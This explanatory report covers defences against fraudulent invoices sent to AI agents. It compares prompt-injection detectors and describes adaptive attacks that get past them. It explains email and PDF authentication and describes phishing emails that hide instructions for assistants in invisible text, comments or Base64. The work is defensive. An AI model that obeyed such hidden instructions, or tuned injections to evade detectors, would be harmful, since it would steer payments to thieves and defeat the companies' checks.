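| Detector | Harmless AgentDojo outputs flagged | AgentDojo tasks blocked | AgentDojo attacks caught | τ-bench attacks caught | BIPIA attacks caught |
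|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |
| Wolf Defender | 0.9% | 3.1% | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 0.6% | 2.1% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Prismor | 6.5% | 17.5% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 69.1% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |

A company that chose its detector by the BIPIA results would pick PIGuard, which caught 95.1% of the attacks there but only 2.1% of those on AgentDojo. At its default threshold, PIGuard also flagged a message confirming that a password had been updated, giving it the highest possible score. An agent usually makes several tool calls per task, so false alarms add up. ProtectAI v2 flagged 30.1% of harmless outputs, which blocked 69.1% of the tasks.

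Liu traces much of the variation to training. PIGuard's developers had trained it on 1,116 full examples from BIPIA, though not on the attacks in Liu's test. They had also included 53 of the 62 attack instructions that Liu planted in τ-bench, but as short separate prompts. When the 62 instructions appeared inside tool outputs, PIGuard caught 52.1% of those in its training data and 55.8% of the others. Horizon-Labs's training data contained none of the attacks, as far as Liu could find, but it did contain instructions hidden in documents and tool outputs, and Horizon-Labs did best on both sets of agent tasks. A company choosing a detector for invoices should therefore test it on its own invoices, in the form the agent receives them in.

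Results varied similarly in other tests. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) reports miss rates from 1% to 97% for three detectors across five kinds of test. In its tests, the larger version of Prompt Guard 2 missed 22% of the attacks in a set of harmful instructions inside documents and 69% in a set of attempts to hijack the model. The smaller version missed 90% and 97%. A badly designed test can also make a classifier look much better than it is. In an early version of the data for *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026), the attacks were about 20 words long and the harmless documents about 120, so a classifier could score almost perfectly by measuring length. The paper fixed this by placing the attacks inside documents.

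Even Liu's figures somewhat overstate the detectors' performance. Liu chose each threshold using the same harmless texts used in the test, whereas a company has to choose one before it knows what will arrive. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) avoids this by fixing the thresholds in advance. Liu also used only published attacks, none adapted to the detector, and therefore describes the detection rates as upper bounds.

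A detector might do better if it were also given the user's request. Liu tested this by giving two general language models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, the request together with each tool output. The models caught between 54% and 78% of the attacks on the two sets of agent tasks, less than the best specialised classifiers. This check goes beyond content inspection because it also uses the request. It would help catch an invoice that told the agent to email a stranger, but it would help much less if the user had asked the agent to pay the invoice and the invoice gave the wrong account.

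### Camouflaged instructions in professional documents

Professional documents are full of legitimate commands. Regulations state what companies "shall" do, and medical papers recommend treatments. *PARSE* (Pai, 2026) tested whether defences could find malicious instructions written in the same style. Its 122 tasks were built on company filings, US federal rules, medical abstracts, AI abstracts and engineers' reports on software failures, using at most the first 500 words of each document. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote a legitimate task, a malicious goal and a passage that pursued the goal in the style of the document. The agent under attack used Claude Haiku 4.5.

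| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Legitimate tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.4% | 91.8% |
| Paraphrasing the document | 24.6% | 82.8% |
| Llama Guard 4, a safety classifier | 18.9% | 64.8% |
| Repeating the agent's instructions after the document | 18.9% | 91.0% |
| Marking the document as external text | 18.9% | 92.6% |
| PARSE | 15.6% | 86.9% |

PARSE, Pai's own defence, rewrites documents instead of blocking them. A language model first judges how much a document directs its reader. PARSE only paraphrases documents that do so very little, which made up 59% of the total. In the others, it scores each sentence for signs of injection, taking the professional field into account, then rewrites the suspicious sentences and checks that the facts are preserved. Among the documents whose records Pai could still analyse, 42.2% of the sentences in malicious passages scored high enough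 for the strongest rewriting, while no legitimate sentence with words such as "shall" or "must" did.

The improvement over no defence is about 12 fewer successful attacks out of 122. If the defence had no effect, a result at least this good would occur 1.4% of the time, which would normally count as significant. But Pai compared seven defences with the undefended agent, and the usual correction for that many comparisons lowers the threshold to 0.71%. Only Llama Guard 4 met it, and with that classifier the agent failed at more than a third of its legitimate tasks. Llama Guard is designed to recognise harmful subjects, such as violence, so a clean result from it gives little evidence about whether business prose contains instructions to the agent. In an earlier test by Pai, the previous version of Llama Guard flagged none of the camouflaged instructions.

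Paraphrasing had reduced successful attacks by 55% to 84% in Pai's earlier tests on artificial documents, but it made almost no difference in the new test. But nobody checked the new test's machine-written attacks by hand, and the same model acted as the agent and judged its answers. The attacks also took no account of how PARSE works. Pai notes that an informed attacker might exploit the step that chooses between light and full treatment, or the rule that all facts must survive. Under that rule, a rewriting tool that worked as intended would also preserve a false account number on the invoice, because the number looks like a fact.

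### When the attacker adapts

An attacker who knows which detector a company uses can revise a message until it passes. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested twelve defences this way, including four detectors. For the detectors, they had a language model propose an injection, try it on the protected agent, and use the agent's response and the detector's score to improve the next attempt, with up to 800 attempts per task.

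With Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent's model and no detector, a standard attack from AgentDojo succeeded 30% of the time and the adaptive attack 100% of the time. PIGuard reduced the standard attack's success rate to 0%, but the adaptive attack still succeeded 71% of the time. With the other three detectors, Protect AI, PromptGuard and Google's Model Armor, the standard attack succeeded 15% to 28% of the time and the adaptive attack 90% to 94%. The agent completed 74% of its ordinary tasks without a detector, but only 39% with either PIGuard or Protect AI. Nasr and colleagues also ran an attack competition with more than 500 participants. In the 29 scenarios where they could compare people with the automated search, at least one participant succeeded in every scenario, while the automated search succeeded in 69%.

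The models in these tests date from 2025, and newer ones may resist more of the attacks that get past a detector. The automated attacker could also see the detector's scores, which a criminal sending invoices to a company would not. Hundreds of failed attempts could also attract attention. David C recommends logging the agent's inputs and failed tool calls, because an attacker will probably need several tries. However, anyone can download many of these detectors and practise on a private copy. Successful searches against Gemini 2.5 Pro typically took between 21 and 46 attempts with a detector, compared with 13 without one, which is a real but small increase in the attacker's work.

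Researchers disagree about whether several detectors together would do much better than one. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) reports that a separate 2025 study broke each of the eight defences it tested more than half the time, and argues for combining signals that work in different ways, because an attacker then has to evade all of them at once. But Nasr and colleagues also bypassed combinations of detectors, and conclude that adding more does not solve the problem. The two views are compatible if the combined detectors all judge the wording, since one innocent-looking message can then pass them all. *Beyond Pattern Matching* gives provenance as an example of a signal that attackers cannot easily change.

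Some newer defences have better reported results. *MINE* (2026) removes passages that it measures as out of place in a document before a model answers a question about it. An attack that its developers designed with full knowledge of the method succeeded 4.76% of the time on one set of documents and 23.20% on a set of longer ones. Two simpler defences let through 61% and 80% of the attacks on the first set. These results are encouraging, but the developers tested their own defence against one type of attack, and the model was answering questions, not using tools. Developers had also reported attack success rates near zero for most of the defences that Nasr and colleagues later broke.

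### Ten thousand invoices

Suppose a company receives 10,000 invoices, of which 200 are forged. Half of the forgeries contain hidden instructions, and the other half contain only a false account number. A detector flags 95% of the invoices with hidden instructions and 1% of all other invoices. These rates are hypothetical, though PIGuard came close to them on BIPIA.

| Invoices | Received | Flagged | Passed |
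|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine | 9,800 | 98 | 9,702 |
| Forged, with hidden instructions | 100 | 95 | 5 |
| Forged, with only a false account | 100 | 1 | 99 |
| Total | 10,000 | 194 | 9,806 |

Of the invoices that pass, 104 are forged, and 99 of those contain no hidden instruction. Inspection has reduced the share of forgeries from 2% to 1.06%. The share of invoices with hidden instructions, which the detector was built to find, has fallen much further, from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 2,000. A genuine invoice is about 20 times as likely to pass as one with hidden instructions (99% against 5%), but exactly as likely to pass as one with only a false account (99% against 99%). A clean result is therefore good evidence that an invoice contains no hidden instructions, but no evidence against a forgery that only gives a false account.

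The argument for using a detector as a filter is that it needs no change to the agent or its model and stops 95 attacks that might otherwise have reached the payment tool. Despite their results, Nasr and colleagues call detectors a "useful—but limited" part of a defence because detectors block some unsophisticated attacks. Liu recommends combining a detector with restrictions on what the agent can do.

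Somebody also has to review the 194 flagged invoices, 98 of which are genuine. When attacks are rarer, a larger share of the flagged invoices is genuine. If 10 of 10,000 invoices contained hidden instructions, the detector would flag about 110, and only 9 or 10 of those would contain an attack.

The benefit depends heavily on the 95% detection rate. If the detector caught only 2.1% of the hidden instructions, as PIGuard did on AgentDojo, about 98 of the 100 would pass and 1.99% of the passed invoices would be forged, almost the same as before inspection. A perfect injection detector with the same 1% false-alarm rate would stop all 100, but 99 forgeries would remain among the 9,801 passed invoices, or 1.01%.

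## What email authentication shows about a sender

In the example of the ten thousand invoices, inspection let through 99 of the 100 forgeries whose only fault was a false account number. The buyer's mail server has evidence about those forgeries that is not in the PDF. It can identify the computer that delivered the email and test any signature that the sending company's server added. The SPF, DKIM and DMARC standards use this evidence.

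An email has two sender addresses. The sending server gives the receiving server an envelope address, where reports of failed delivery go. The message itself has a "From" line with the address the recipient sees. The two addresses can differ for good reasons, such as when a supplier hires a billing service to send its invoices and handle failed deliveries. But a thief can also put their own address on the envelope and the supplier's address in the "From" line.

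All three checks rely on records that a domain's owner publishes in the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's public directory of domain names. In an email address, the domain is the part after the @. DNS is the trust anchor for these checks because the buyer's server gets the records independently of the email. In the examples below, the supplier owns supplier.example and the buyer owns buyer.example.

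### The three checks

Sender Policy Framework (SPF) tests whether the computer that delivered the email may send mail for the envelope domain:

1. The sending server connects from a numerical internet address and gives an envelope address, such as bounces@supplier.example.
2. The buyer's server looks up the SPF record of supplier.example, which lists the internet addresses that may send its mail.
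3. SPF passes if the sending server's internet address is on the list.

An SPF result covers only the envelope domain. A thief who owns thief.example can publish an SPF record for it, pass SPF from a rented server, and still put the supplier's address in the "From" header.

DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM) uses a digital signature:

1. The supplier's mail server computes a hash of the email's body, including any attachments.
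2. It signs this hash together with selected header fields, which must include "From", and adds the signature and the name of the signing domain to the email.
3. The buyer's server fetches that domain's public key from DNS, recomputes the hash and tests the signature.

A pass shows that somebody with the domain's private key signed those parts of the email and that nobody has changed them since. The signature does not cover the envelope or any header fields the signer left out. The signer can also sign only the first part of the body, in which case text added after that part does not break the signature. As with SPF, the thief can get a pass by signing for thief.example.

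DMARC connects these results to the "From" line. Herr and Levine (2026), in *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)*, define the current version, which the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) published in May as RFC 9989. It replaced RFC 7489, an informational document from 2015, and put DMARC on the IETF's standards track. An email passes DMARC if the domain in "From" has a DMARC record and at least one of these conditions holds:

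- SPF passes, and the envelope domain aligns with the "From" domain.
- A DKIM signature passes, and the signing domain aligns with the "From" domain.

In "relaxed" mode, domains align if they belong to the same organisation's domain, as mail.supplier.example and supplier.example do. In "strict" mode, they must be identical. The domain owner chooses the mode, and according to Herr and Levine, nearly all owners have found relaxed mode sufficient. An email with several DKIM signatures needs only one that is valid and aligned.

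### Reading one set of results

The receiving server writes its results into a header field of the email. For a genuine invoice that the supplier sends through a billing service, the field might look like this:

```
Authentication-Results: mx.buyer.example;
  spf=pass smtp.mailfrom=billing-service.example;
  dkim=pass header.d=supplier.example;
  dmarc=pass header.from=supplier.example
```

The first line names the server that ran the checks. SPF passed for the billing service's domain, which does not align with the "From" domain, so this pass does not count towards DMARC. DKIM passed for supplier.example, which does align, so the email passes DMARC.

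If the thief sends an invoice from thief.example with the supplier's address in "From", the results might be:

```
Authentication-Results: mx.buyer.example;
  spf=pass smtp.mailfrom=thief.example;
  dkim=pass header.d=thief.example;
  dmarc=fail header.from=supplier.example
```

Two of the three checks passed, but only for the thief's domain. A program that just looked for the word "pass" would accept this email. The program also has to check which domain each result applies to. Only the DMARC line concerns the address in "From".

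The thief can also add a header field in this format before sending the email, listing three passes and putting the name mx.buyer.example on the first line. The buyer should therefore trust only the field that its own server added, and should set up that server to delete any incoming field that uses its name. If a filtering service receives the company's mail first, the buyer should rely on that service's results instead. A server behind the filter receives its connection from the filter, so its own SPF check would test the filter rather than the computer that sent the email. A statement in the email body that the sender has passed verification is not evidence. Ordinary software should read the results and keep them attached to the message, because a model can lose track of even a correct sender field.

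### What a pass leaves open

Herr and Levine write that a DMARC pass "indicates only that the use of the Author Domain has been validated". This means that the owner of the domain in the "From" field (the Author Domain) authorised its use for that message. They add that this authorisation is not a claim about the message or the domain owner, so a pass does not guarantee that delivering the message is safe or desirable. A pass does reliably link the message to a domain, so the receiver can judge the message by that domain's past behaviour.

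This link is strong evidence that an impostor did not forge the supplier's address. An impostor with old invoices can imitate almost everything about the supplier's PDF. But to get a new email with supplier.example in "From" past DMARC, the impostor needs access to a server the supplier has authorised, the supplier's private key or the supplier's DNS records.

Many frauds need none of these. The email can pass DMARC in each of the following cases if the domain's owner has set DMARC up correctly.

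| The invoice email | Domain that passes | What the pass does not show |
|---|---|---|
| Comes from billing@supp1ier.example, with the digit 1 in place of the letter l | supp1ier.example | That the domain belongs to the supplier |
| Comes from a free mail service, with the supplier's name as the display name | The mail service's domain | That the supplier owns the account |
| Comes from an intruder in the supplier's billing mailbox | supplier.example | Who is using the mailbox |
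| Comes from another employee of the supplier, who writes as billing@supplier.example | supplier.example | Which user of the domain wrote it |
| Comes from the supplier's clerk, with a PDF that somebody else wrote | supplier.example | Who wrote the PDF |

Herr and Levine state that DMARC does not address lookalike domains or misleading display names. A display name is the free text that many mail programs show in place of the address, and the sender can put anything there. Software can catch both tricks by comparing the full "From" domain with the one in the company's supplier record. People often overlook the digit in supp1ier.example, but a program can detect that it differs from supplier.example. The comparison works only if the company took the supplier's domain from a contract or an earlier confirmed contact, because a domain copied from the suspicious email will match.

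Comparing domains does not help against another user of the same domain, because SPF and DKIM authenticate the domain and not the part of the address before the @. The supplier's server settings determine whether a warehouse worker there can send mail as the billing department, and the buyer usually cannot see those settings. Free mail services have millions of users on one domain, so a pass for such a domain is very weak evidence of who wrote the message.

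Shared sending services raise a similar problem. Many customers use the same mail relay, so knowing that an email came through it does not identify the customer who sent it. DQ Channels' *Sneaky 2FA phishing kit evolves new tricks to bypass security checks* describes a phishing campaign whose operators sent their emails through Google's relay, but it does not give the DMARC results.

If a supplier's email passes DKIM and the signature covers the whole body, an attached PDF has not changed since the supplier's server signed the email. But the server signs whatever its users attach, including files they received from someone else. Only a signature on the PDF itself could provide evidence of the file's origin.

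### Hijacked accounts

An intruder in a supplier's mailbox sends mail through the supplier's own servers, which normally sign it like any other message. Australia's national cyber security centre says business email compromise often hits small businesses because they approve payments and account changes based on an email, without independent verification, according to *The new phishing trick aimed at the AI reading your inbox* in *Dynamic Business*.

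Barracuda's *AI-enabled email accounts could become the ultimate insider threat* (2026) describes a controlled test of such an attack by the company, which sells email security products. Its researchers took over a chief executive's account with Microsoft's Copilot assistant. They asked Copilot about recent financial activity, and it found a payment of $247,500 awaiting final approval. They then used the executive's mailbox to ask for a change to the destination bank account.

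IDM's *Attackers Weaponise Copilot in Controlled Test* adds that the request mentioned a real transaction and matched the executive's style. Forwarding rules in the mailbox intercepted confirmation messages, and the researchers used the assistant to find and remove traces of the fraud. ThaiCERT's *AI-Linked Email Accounts Could Become a New Insider Threat in Organizations* reports that traditional security systems missed the activity because every email came from a legitimate, authenticated account.

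The accounts of the test do not mention DMARC, and many companies do not run it on mail between their own staff. The test still shows why a DMARC pass would give little assurance. If the buyer replies to the invoice email to ask whether the new account number is right, an intruder in the supplier's mailbox can intercept the question and send an answer that would also pass DMARC.

Two-step login makes hijacking an account harder but does not rule it out. In the campaign DQ Channels describes, the criminals' website sat between the victim and Microsoft's real login page. It passed on the password and the second login step, then copied the session cookie, the data that keeps a user logged in. With that cookie, a criminal may be able to use the account without logging in again.

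### Why genuine mail fails

A DMARC failure can also have an innocent cause. Suppose the supplier still sends invoices to an old address of the buyer's, and a server there forwards them to the new mailbox. SPF fails because the forwarding server is not on the supplier's SPF list. Some forwarding servers replace the envelope address with one of their own, so SPF passes, but for the forwarder's domain, which does not align with "From". The DKIM signature normally remains valid as long as the forwarder doesn't change anything the signature covers.

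Mailing lists often add a tag to the subject line or a footer to the text, and either change can break the supplier's signature. SPF passes only for the list's domain, so if the signature breaks, the email has no aligned pass.

| Route of the email | SPF | DKIM | DMARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight from the supplier | Pass, aligned | Pass, aligned | Pass |
| Forwarded unchanged | Fail, or pass for the forwarder | Pass, aligned | Pass |
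| Forwarded unchanged, but the supplier does not use DKIM | Fail, or pass for the forwarder | None | Fail |
| Through a mailing list that adds a footer | Pass for the list | Fail | Fail |
| Through a list that also puts its own address in "From" | Pass, aligned with the list | Pass, if the list signs | Pass for the list's domain |
| From an impostor with the supplier's address in "From" | Pass for the impostor | None, or pass for the impostor | Fail |

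The genuine email with a footer and the impostor's email both fail DMARC. Herr and Levine describe failing messages as "not necessarily associated" with the "From" domain because some authorised messages fail. A failure should therefore not count against the domain's reputation. They recommend that domain owners use both SPF and DKIM, which would let the supplier's forwarded invoice in the third row pass. Mailing lists that put their own address in "From" avoid the failure, but the pass then applies to the list, not the author.

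In a DMARC record, a domain's owner also states how it regards mail that fails the check. The value "none" means the owner has no preference, "quarantine" means it considers such mail suspicious but possibly valid, and "reject" means it considers a failure a clear sign that the use of the domain is not valid. Herr and Levine let receivers honour this preference but do not require it, and note that receivers commonly use DMARC as one input to more complex filtering. The mail server may therefore deliver an email that failed, even when the supplier's record is set to "reject", so an agent cannot assume that every message in its inbox has passed DMARC.

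How much an authentication failure means depends on how the supplier's email usually arrives. If its invoices have come straight from its own server and passed for three years, a failure on one that gives a new bank account is a strong warning. If they usually come through a forwarding address that breaks authentication, a failure is normal. In both cases the sender is unverified, and the buyer needs other evidence before using the account number.

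Invented rates can illustrate how the two kinds of error add up. Suppose that 200 of the same 10,000 invoices are forged, and that 2% of the 9,800 genuine ones fail DMARC because of forwarding or faulty settings. Another 50 failures are forgeries with the supplier's exact domain in "From". Of the 246 failures, 196, or about 80%, are then genuine invoices, while the other 150 forgeries pass. If 130 of those come from lookalike domains or free mail services, comparing the domain with the supplier record catches them. The remaining 20, sent from hijacked mailboxes, pass both checks.

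### Suppliers without DMARC, and the work on DKIM2

DMARC is voluntary, and if the supplier has published no DMARC record, even its genuine emails cannot pass. This result is different from a failure, although a poorly written program may treat them the same way. The buyer can still check whether the email has a valid DKIM signature for supplier.example, which provides much of the same evidence as a DMARC pass.

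Large mail providers have pushed senders to publish DMARC records. Since February 2024, Google has required one from anyone who sends about 5,000 or more messages a day to personal Gmail accounts. A record with the policy "none" meets this requirement but doesn't ask receivers to act on failures, so a count of domains with records overstates how many ask for action. A supplier that emails a few dozen invoices a month is far below Google's threshold. DMARC records are public, so the buyer can check in advance which suppliers' emails should raise questions if they arrive without a DMARC pass.

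DKIM also does not stop anyone who holds a signed email from resending it unchanged to other people, because the signature does not cover the envelope. Alignment does not fix this. The signature still verifies, so the copy can pass DMARC. An old invoice resent this way can lead to the double payment described earlier, and the buyer again has to rely on its ledger to catch it.

The IETF's DKIM working group began work on a successor, DKIM2, in 2025. In the early drafts, each server that handles a message adds a signature that also covers the envelope's sender and recipient, and a mailing list that changes the text records how to undo the change. A receiver could then verify the original text and detect a copy sent to someone the signer had not addressed. RFC 9989 counts only SPF and DKIM results but allows other mechanisms to be added later, as long as each one yields a domain that the receiver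 can compare with "From". A DKIM2 signature would therefore still identify a domain rather than the person who sent the message.

### A phishing email aimed at a person and an assistant

On 7 October 2026, Barracuda described a phishing campaign that combined deceptive sender details with hidden instructions for an AI assistant. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the sample email looked like internal correspondence, with the same mailbox in both "From" and "To". The address's public-sector domain and the email's trusted spam score helped it get past reputation-based filters.

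The email carried a password-protected attachment and gave the password in the message text, so a person could open the attachment but many security tools could not inspect it. The email also contained a hidden prompt injection that could make the recipient's assistant describe the email as legitimate or urgent, drawing attention back to a message the recipient had ignored. According to Infosecurity Magazine, attackers often hide such instructions in HTML comments, text styled to be invisible, Base64 (which encodes data as letters and digits) or characters that have no width on the screen. Arntz (2026), in *Phishing emails are baiting your AI assistant*, points out that whether the hidden text reaches the model depends on how the tool extracts the email.

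Neither account gives the email's SPF, DKIM or DMARC results, which would help explain how it was sent. If the criminals had typed the public-sector address into "From" on their own server, DMARC should have failed, provided the domain had a DMARC record. If they had taken over a real mailbox and sent the email from it to itself, with the victims as hidden recipients, DMARC would probably have passed. Matching "From" and "To" addresses fit both explanations, and a trusted spam score doesn't show which is right because it only estimates whether the email is spam. Criminals who take over a mailbox on a respected domain can even benefit from that domain's reputation.

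Another of Barracuda's examples resembles the case of the supplier's invoice. An invoice email contained hidden instructions for the assistant summarising it to list a change to a vendor's payment details as a priority action. Arntz explains that the attacker is trying to turn a fraudulent request into the assistant's own recommendation. An employee who would doubt the email might still act on an item in a task list.

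Barracuda did not state how widespread the campaign was, and it sells protection against such emails. Barracuda's *Threat Spotlight* (2025) had already described the method of placing malicious prompts inside harmless-looking emails. The company recommends stripping hidden elements before an email reaches the model and having a person approve payments and changes to vendor details. That person should see the original email and its authentication results as well as the assistant's summary, which may repeat the attacker's request.

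## What signatures and origin records in a file show

SPF, DKIM and DMARC results apply to a single email. If an employee saves a supplier's PDF invoice to a shared folder, an agent that opens it there does not have those results. A signature inside the PDF stays with the file, even if a thief obtains the invoice and sends it from another address. The signature would still identify the supplier as the signer, but nothing in the file would show that the thief sent it.

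### Checking a signed PDF

A PDF signature is stored inside the file it protects, so it cannot cover itself. The signing software leaves a gap for it and records which bytes on either side were signed. In a file of 120,000 bytes, that record might be [0 80000 96000 24000], meaning that the signature covers the first 80,000 bytes and the 24,000 bytes starting at position 96,000. The 16,000 bytes in between hold the signature and usually the signer's certificate.

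To verify the invoice, the buyer's software does the following:

1. It checks that the signed ranges cover the whole file except the gap.
2. It computes the hash of the signed bytes and tests the signature against it with the public key in the signer's certificate.
3. It follows the certificate chain, because a higher authority may have certified the one that issued the signer's certificate, and checks each certificate's signature, dates and permitted uses.
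4. It checks that the chain ends at a trust anchor outside the PDF, usually an authority on a list supplied with the software.
5. It checks whether an authority has revoked any of the certificates, for example because a thief stole the private key. Authorities publish lists of revoked certificates or answer queries online.
6. It looks for a timestamp, in which an independent timestamping authority confirms that the signature existed by a certain time. Without one, the signing time comes from the signer's own clock.

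The timestamp matters most after a key is stolen. Suppose a thief steals the supplier's key on 10 March and the authority revokes the certificate the next day. A February timestamp on a signature rules out the thief as the signer, but without a timestamp, the thief could have made the signature after setting the computer's clock back to February.

Some of these checks may not finish, for example when the authority's server is down. The software should then report the signature as undetermined, and the agent should not treat it as valid. A complete certificate chain shows only that an authority accepted a name, and two companies can have similar names. The buyer gets better evidence by comparing the certificate with one the supplier provided when the contract began.

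If every check succeeds, somebody with the supplier's private key signed these bytes and nobody has changed them since. But billing software may sign every invoice automatically, so perhaps nobody at the supplier has read this one. The signer may not be the author, since companies often sign contracts that the other side's lawyers drafted. If the supplier uses an online signing service, the certificate may name the service instead of the supplier. The supplier may also have cancelled the invoice after signing it. A signed file can still contain a wrong amount or a hidden instruction.

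### Changing what a signed PDF displays

A valid signature doesn't prove that a file displays what the signer saw, because the signature covers only the file's bytes. Popescu (2012), in *Hiding Malicious Content in PDF Documents*, demonstrated this with a file that could open as a PDF or as an image with different content. The victim opened the PDF and signed it. The attacker then changed the file's extension so that it opened as the image, and the signature remained valid because the file's bytes had not changed.

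Attackers have also exploited incremental updates, a normal feature of PDFs that lets software change a file by adding new material at the end. The new material takes precedence over the old without overwriting it. People need this feature to add a comment or a second signature to a signed contract. The earlier signature still matches the bytes it covers, so the PDF viewer has to determine whether the addition is harmless.

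In 2019, Mladenov and colleagues found that almost all the PDF viewers they tested could display altered content in a signed PDF while reporting the signature as valid. Vendors fixed those flaws, partly by listing the kinds of change that an update must not make. Mainka, Mladenov and Rohlmann then tested the repaired versions with a different method in *Shadow Attacks* (2021). The attacker prepares a document that contains both visible and hidden content, and someone else signs it. The attacker then adds a well-formed update that makes the hidden content visible. Many viewers accepted the update because it used only legitimate features.

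Of the 29 viewers, 16 were vulnerable, including Adobe Acrobat and Foxit Reader. Another 10 had a limited vulnerability: they gave the same warning for the attack as for a permitted change such as a second signature, so users could not tell the two apart. Mainka and colleagues reported the flaws to the vendors and checked again seven months later. In that second check, in December 2020, 15 of the 26 affected applications had fixes, six were still vulnerable, and five had not been updated. Adobe's fix compares the document with and without the later update, and LibreOffice's notifies the user whenever a signed document has later additions.

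This attack requires access to the document before anyone signs it, and it can reveal only content that was already in the file at that point. It is therefore a greater threat to a contract that one party drafts and another signs than to an invoice that the supplier's own system creates and signs.

The figures are nearly six years old, so they do not show how today's viewers behave. They also provide little evidence about agents, which usually read PDFs through software libraries. Mainka and colleagues excluded such libraries from the test because libraries do not display pages. A company cannot assume that its agent's tools have the protections Adobe added to Acrobat. *A Technique for the Detection of PDF Tampering or Forgery* (2025) observes that defences against these attacks protect only the signature and are hard to extend to the rest of a PDF.

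### Signed emails: S/MIME and OpenPGP

S/MIME and OpenPGP are two standards for signing and encrypting messages. With S/MIME, the clerk's mail program signs the body of the email, including attachments, and adds the clerk's certificate. The buyer's software verifies the signature, follows the certificate chain to a trust anchor, checks whether the certificate has been revoked, and compares the email address in the certificate with the one in the "From" field.

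DKIM identifies only a domain, whereas an S/MIME certificate can identify one mailbox or person. If each employee has a separate key, the warehouse worker cannot sign as the billing clerk. An intruder who has only the clerk's mailbox password cannot do so either if the key is on the clerk's computer. But if the supplier's mail server signs every outgoing message automatically, it will sign the intruder's messages too.

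OpenPGP uses the same kind of signature but doesn't depend on certificate authorities. Anyone can create a key and attach any name to it. The buyer can confirm the key by calling the supplier and comparing the key's fingerprint, which is a short string computed from the key. The buyer can instead rely on other people who have vouched for the key by signing it. OpenPGP can produce a separate signature file for a PDF, which people can store and forward with the document.

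A valid signature under either standard establishes as much about an email as a valid PDF signature does about a file, and leaves the same questions open. But an email signature covers the whole message, so if the agent saves only the attached PDF, nobody can later use that signature to verify it. Encryption can't replace a signature, because anyone with the buyer's public key can encrypt a message to the buyer.

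### Content Credentials

Content Credentials are signed statements about a file's origin and edits. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that includes Adobe, Google and Microsoft, writes the specification. It published version 2.3 in January 2026 and version 2.4 in April.

The system is best known for photos and video, but it also covers documents. Version 2.3 of C2PA's *Content Credentials* (2026) includes examples of statements about particular passages in Word and PDF files, and according to C2PA's announcement, that version adds support for plain text. In a PDF, the record is an embedded file, according to C2PA's *Content Authenticity for PDF* (2021). Content disarm and reconstruction, which leaves out embedded files, would therefore remove it.

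Each origin record contains a hash of the file and statements about it, such as which program created it and what edits followed. The software or device that created or edited the file signs the record with its private key. To validate the record, another program verifies the signature, checks the signer's certificate against a list of trusted authorities, and recomputes the hash to see whether it matches.

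In C2PA's explainer, "trusted" means that the signer is associated with a known trust list, not that the statements are true. The core specification leaves out the identity of people and organisations, although extensions can add it. A credential on an invoice may therefore show that a particular program produced the PDF without showing that the supplier used that program.

A statement can already be false when it is signed. In *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) describe how Adam Horshack got a Nikon camera to sign an AI-generated image. An organisation can also introduce false statements when it adds credentials to its old files (*Media Integrity and Authentication*, 2026). Even a true record can be incomplete, and verification cannot reveal events that nobody recorded (*Trustworthy synthetic visual media*, 2026). An invoice's record might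 correctly list the program, the date and two edits without showing that the clerk typed the wrong account number.

More detailed records do not solve this problem. C2PA's *A New Implementation Guide for Content Credentials* (2026) describes how credentials can mark which paragraphs of a document an AI system changed. But a buyer who learns that AI wrote the payment line still doesn't know who owns the account it lists.

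Golaszewski and colleagues, including a researcher at the US National Security Agency, analysed versions 2.2 to 2.4 of the specification. They consider it promising but advise against relying on it yet for financial disclosures or legal evidence. One reason is that it makes revocation checks optional, to protect privacy. Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025, but months later an Adobe tool still reported the signature as valid, while another tool reported it as invalid. The researchers could also replace timestamps without detection, and change data that the hash doesn't cover, such as a photo's location.

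For invoices, the missing revocation checks are the most serious of these problems, because they let a thief keep using a stolen key. The parts left out of the hash should matter less, because the specification allows only metadata and the record itself to be excluded, so the hash must still cover the account number on the page. Golaszewski and colleagues say that version 2.3 of the specification adopted some of their suggestions but that version 2.4 addresses none of their concerns.

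A missing origin record means little. Adding one is optional, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists screenshots, re-encoding and most upload paths among the things that remove it. C2PA's remedy is to find a copy of the record stored online, using an invisible watermark or a fingerprint of the content.

Under version 2.3, an intact origin record without a timestamp becomes invalid once the signer's certificate expires. An image from an Arizona government pilot passed validation in January 2025 and failed a year later, although the file had not changed (Golaszewski et al.).

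### Four signed invoices

Suppose an invoice has the supplier's letterhead but a valid signature from Harbour Trade Services, a company the buyer has never heard of. The buyer knows that the holder of the signing key signed the file and that a certificate authority accepted Harbour's name, but not whether Harbour is honest or has any connection with the supplier. A program that checks only whether the signature is valid will accept the invoice, so it must also compare the signer with the supplier's record. If the supplier confirms by phone that Harbour now does its billing, the buyer can store the certificate and recognise it next time.

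An old signed invoice that someone resends will pass every signature check, so the buyer needs its ledger to catch the duplicate. A timestamp from last June shows that the signature existed by then, but not when someone sent this copy. If the file has Content Credentials, replacing the timestamp might make the file appear newly signed.

The ledger offers no such protection when the old document is a notice of new bank details. Suppose the supplier announced a move to one bank in 2023 and to another in 2025, both in signed notices. Anyone who resends the 2023 notice could get the buyer to switch payments back to an account the supplier no longer uses. The supplier can prevent this by numbering its notices in the signed text, so that the buyer can reject any notice numbered lower than the latest. The text should also name the buyer. Otherwise someone could send one customer's signed notice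 to another.

Suppose someone appends 5,000 bytes to the 120,000-byte invoice, including a new payment line. The signature is still valid for the first 120,000 bytes, but the file is now 125,000 bytes long. The agent's software should detect the difference. It can recover the signed version by discarding everything after byte 120,000, then extract the text from that version. For invoices, the company could reject any signed file with later additions, because invoices rarely need a second signature. The same rule for contracts would block ordinary countersigned copies.

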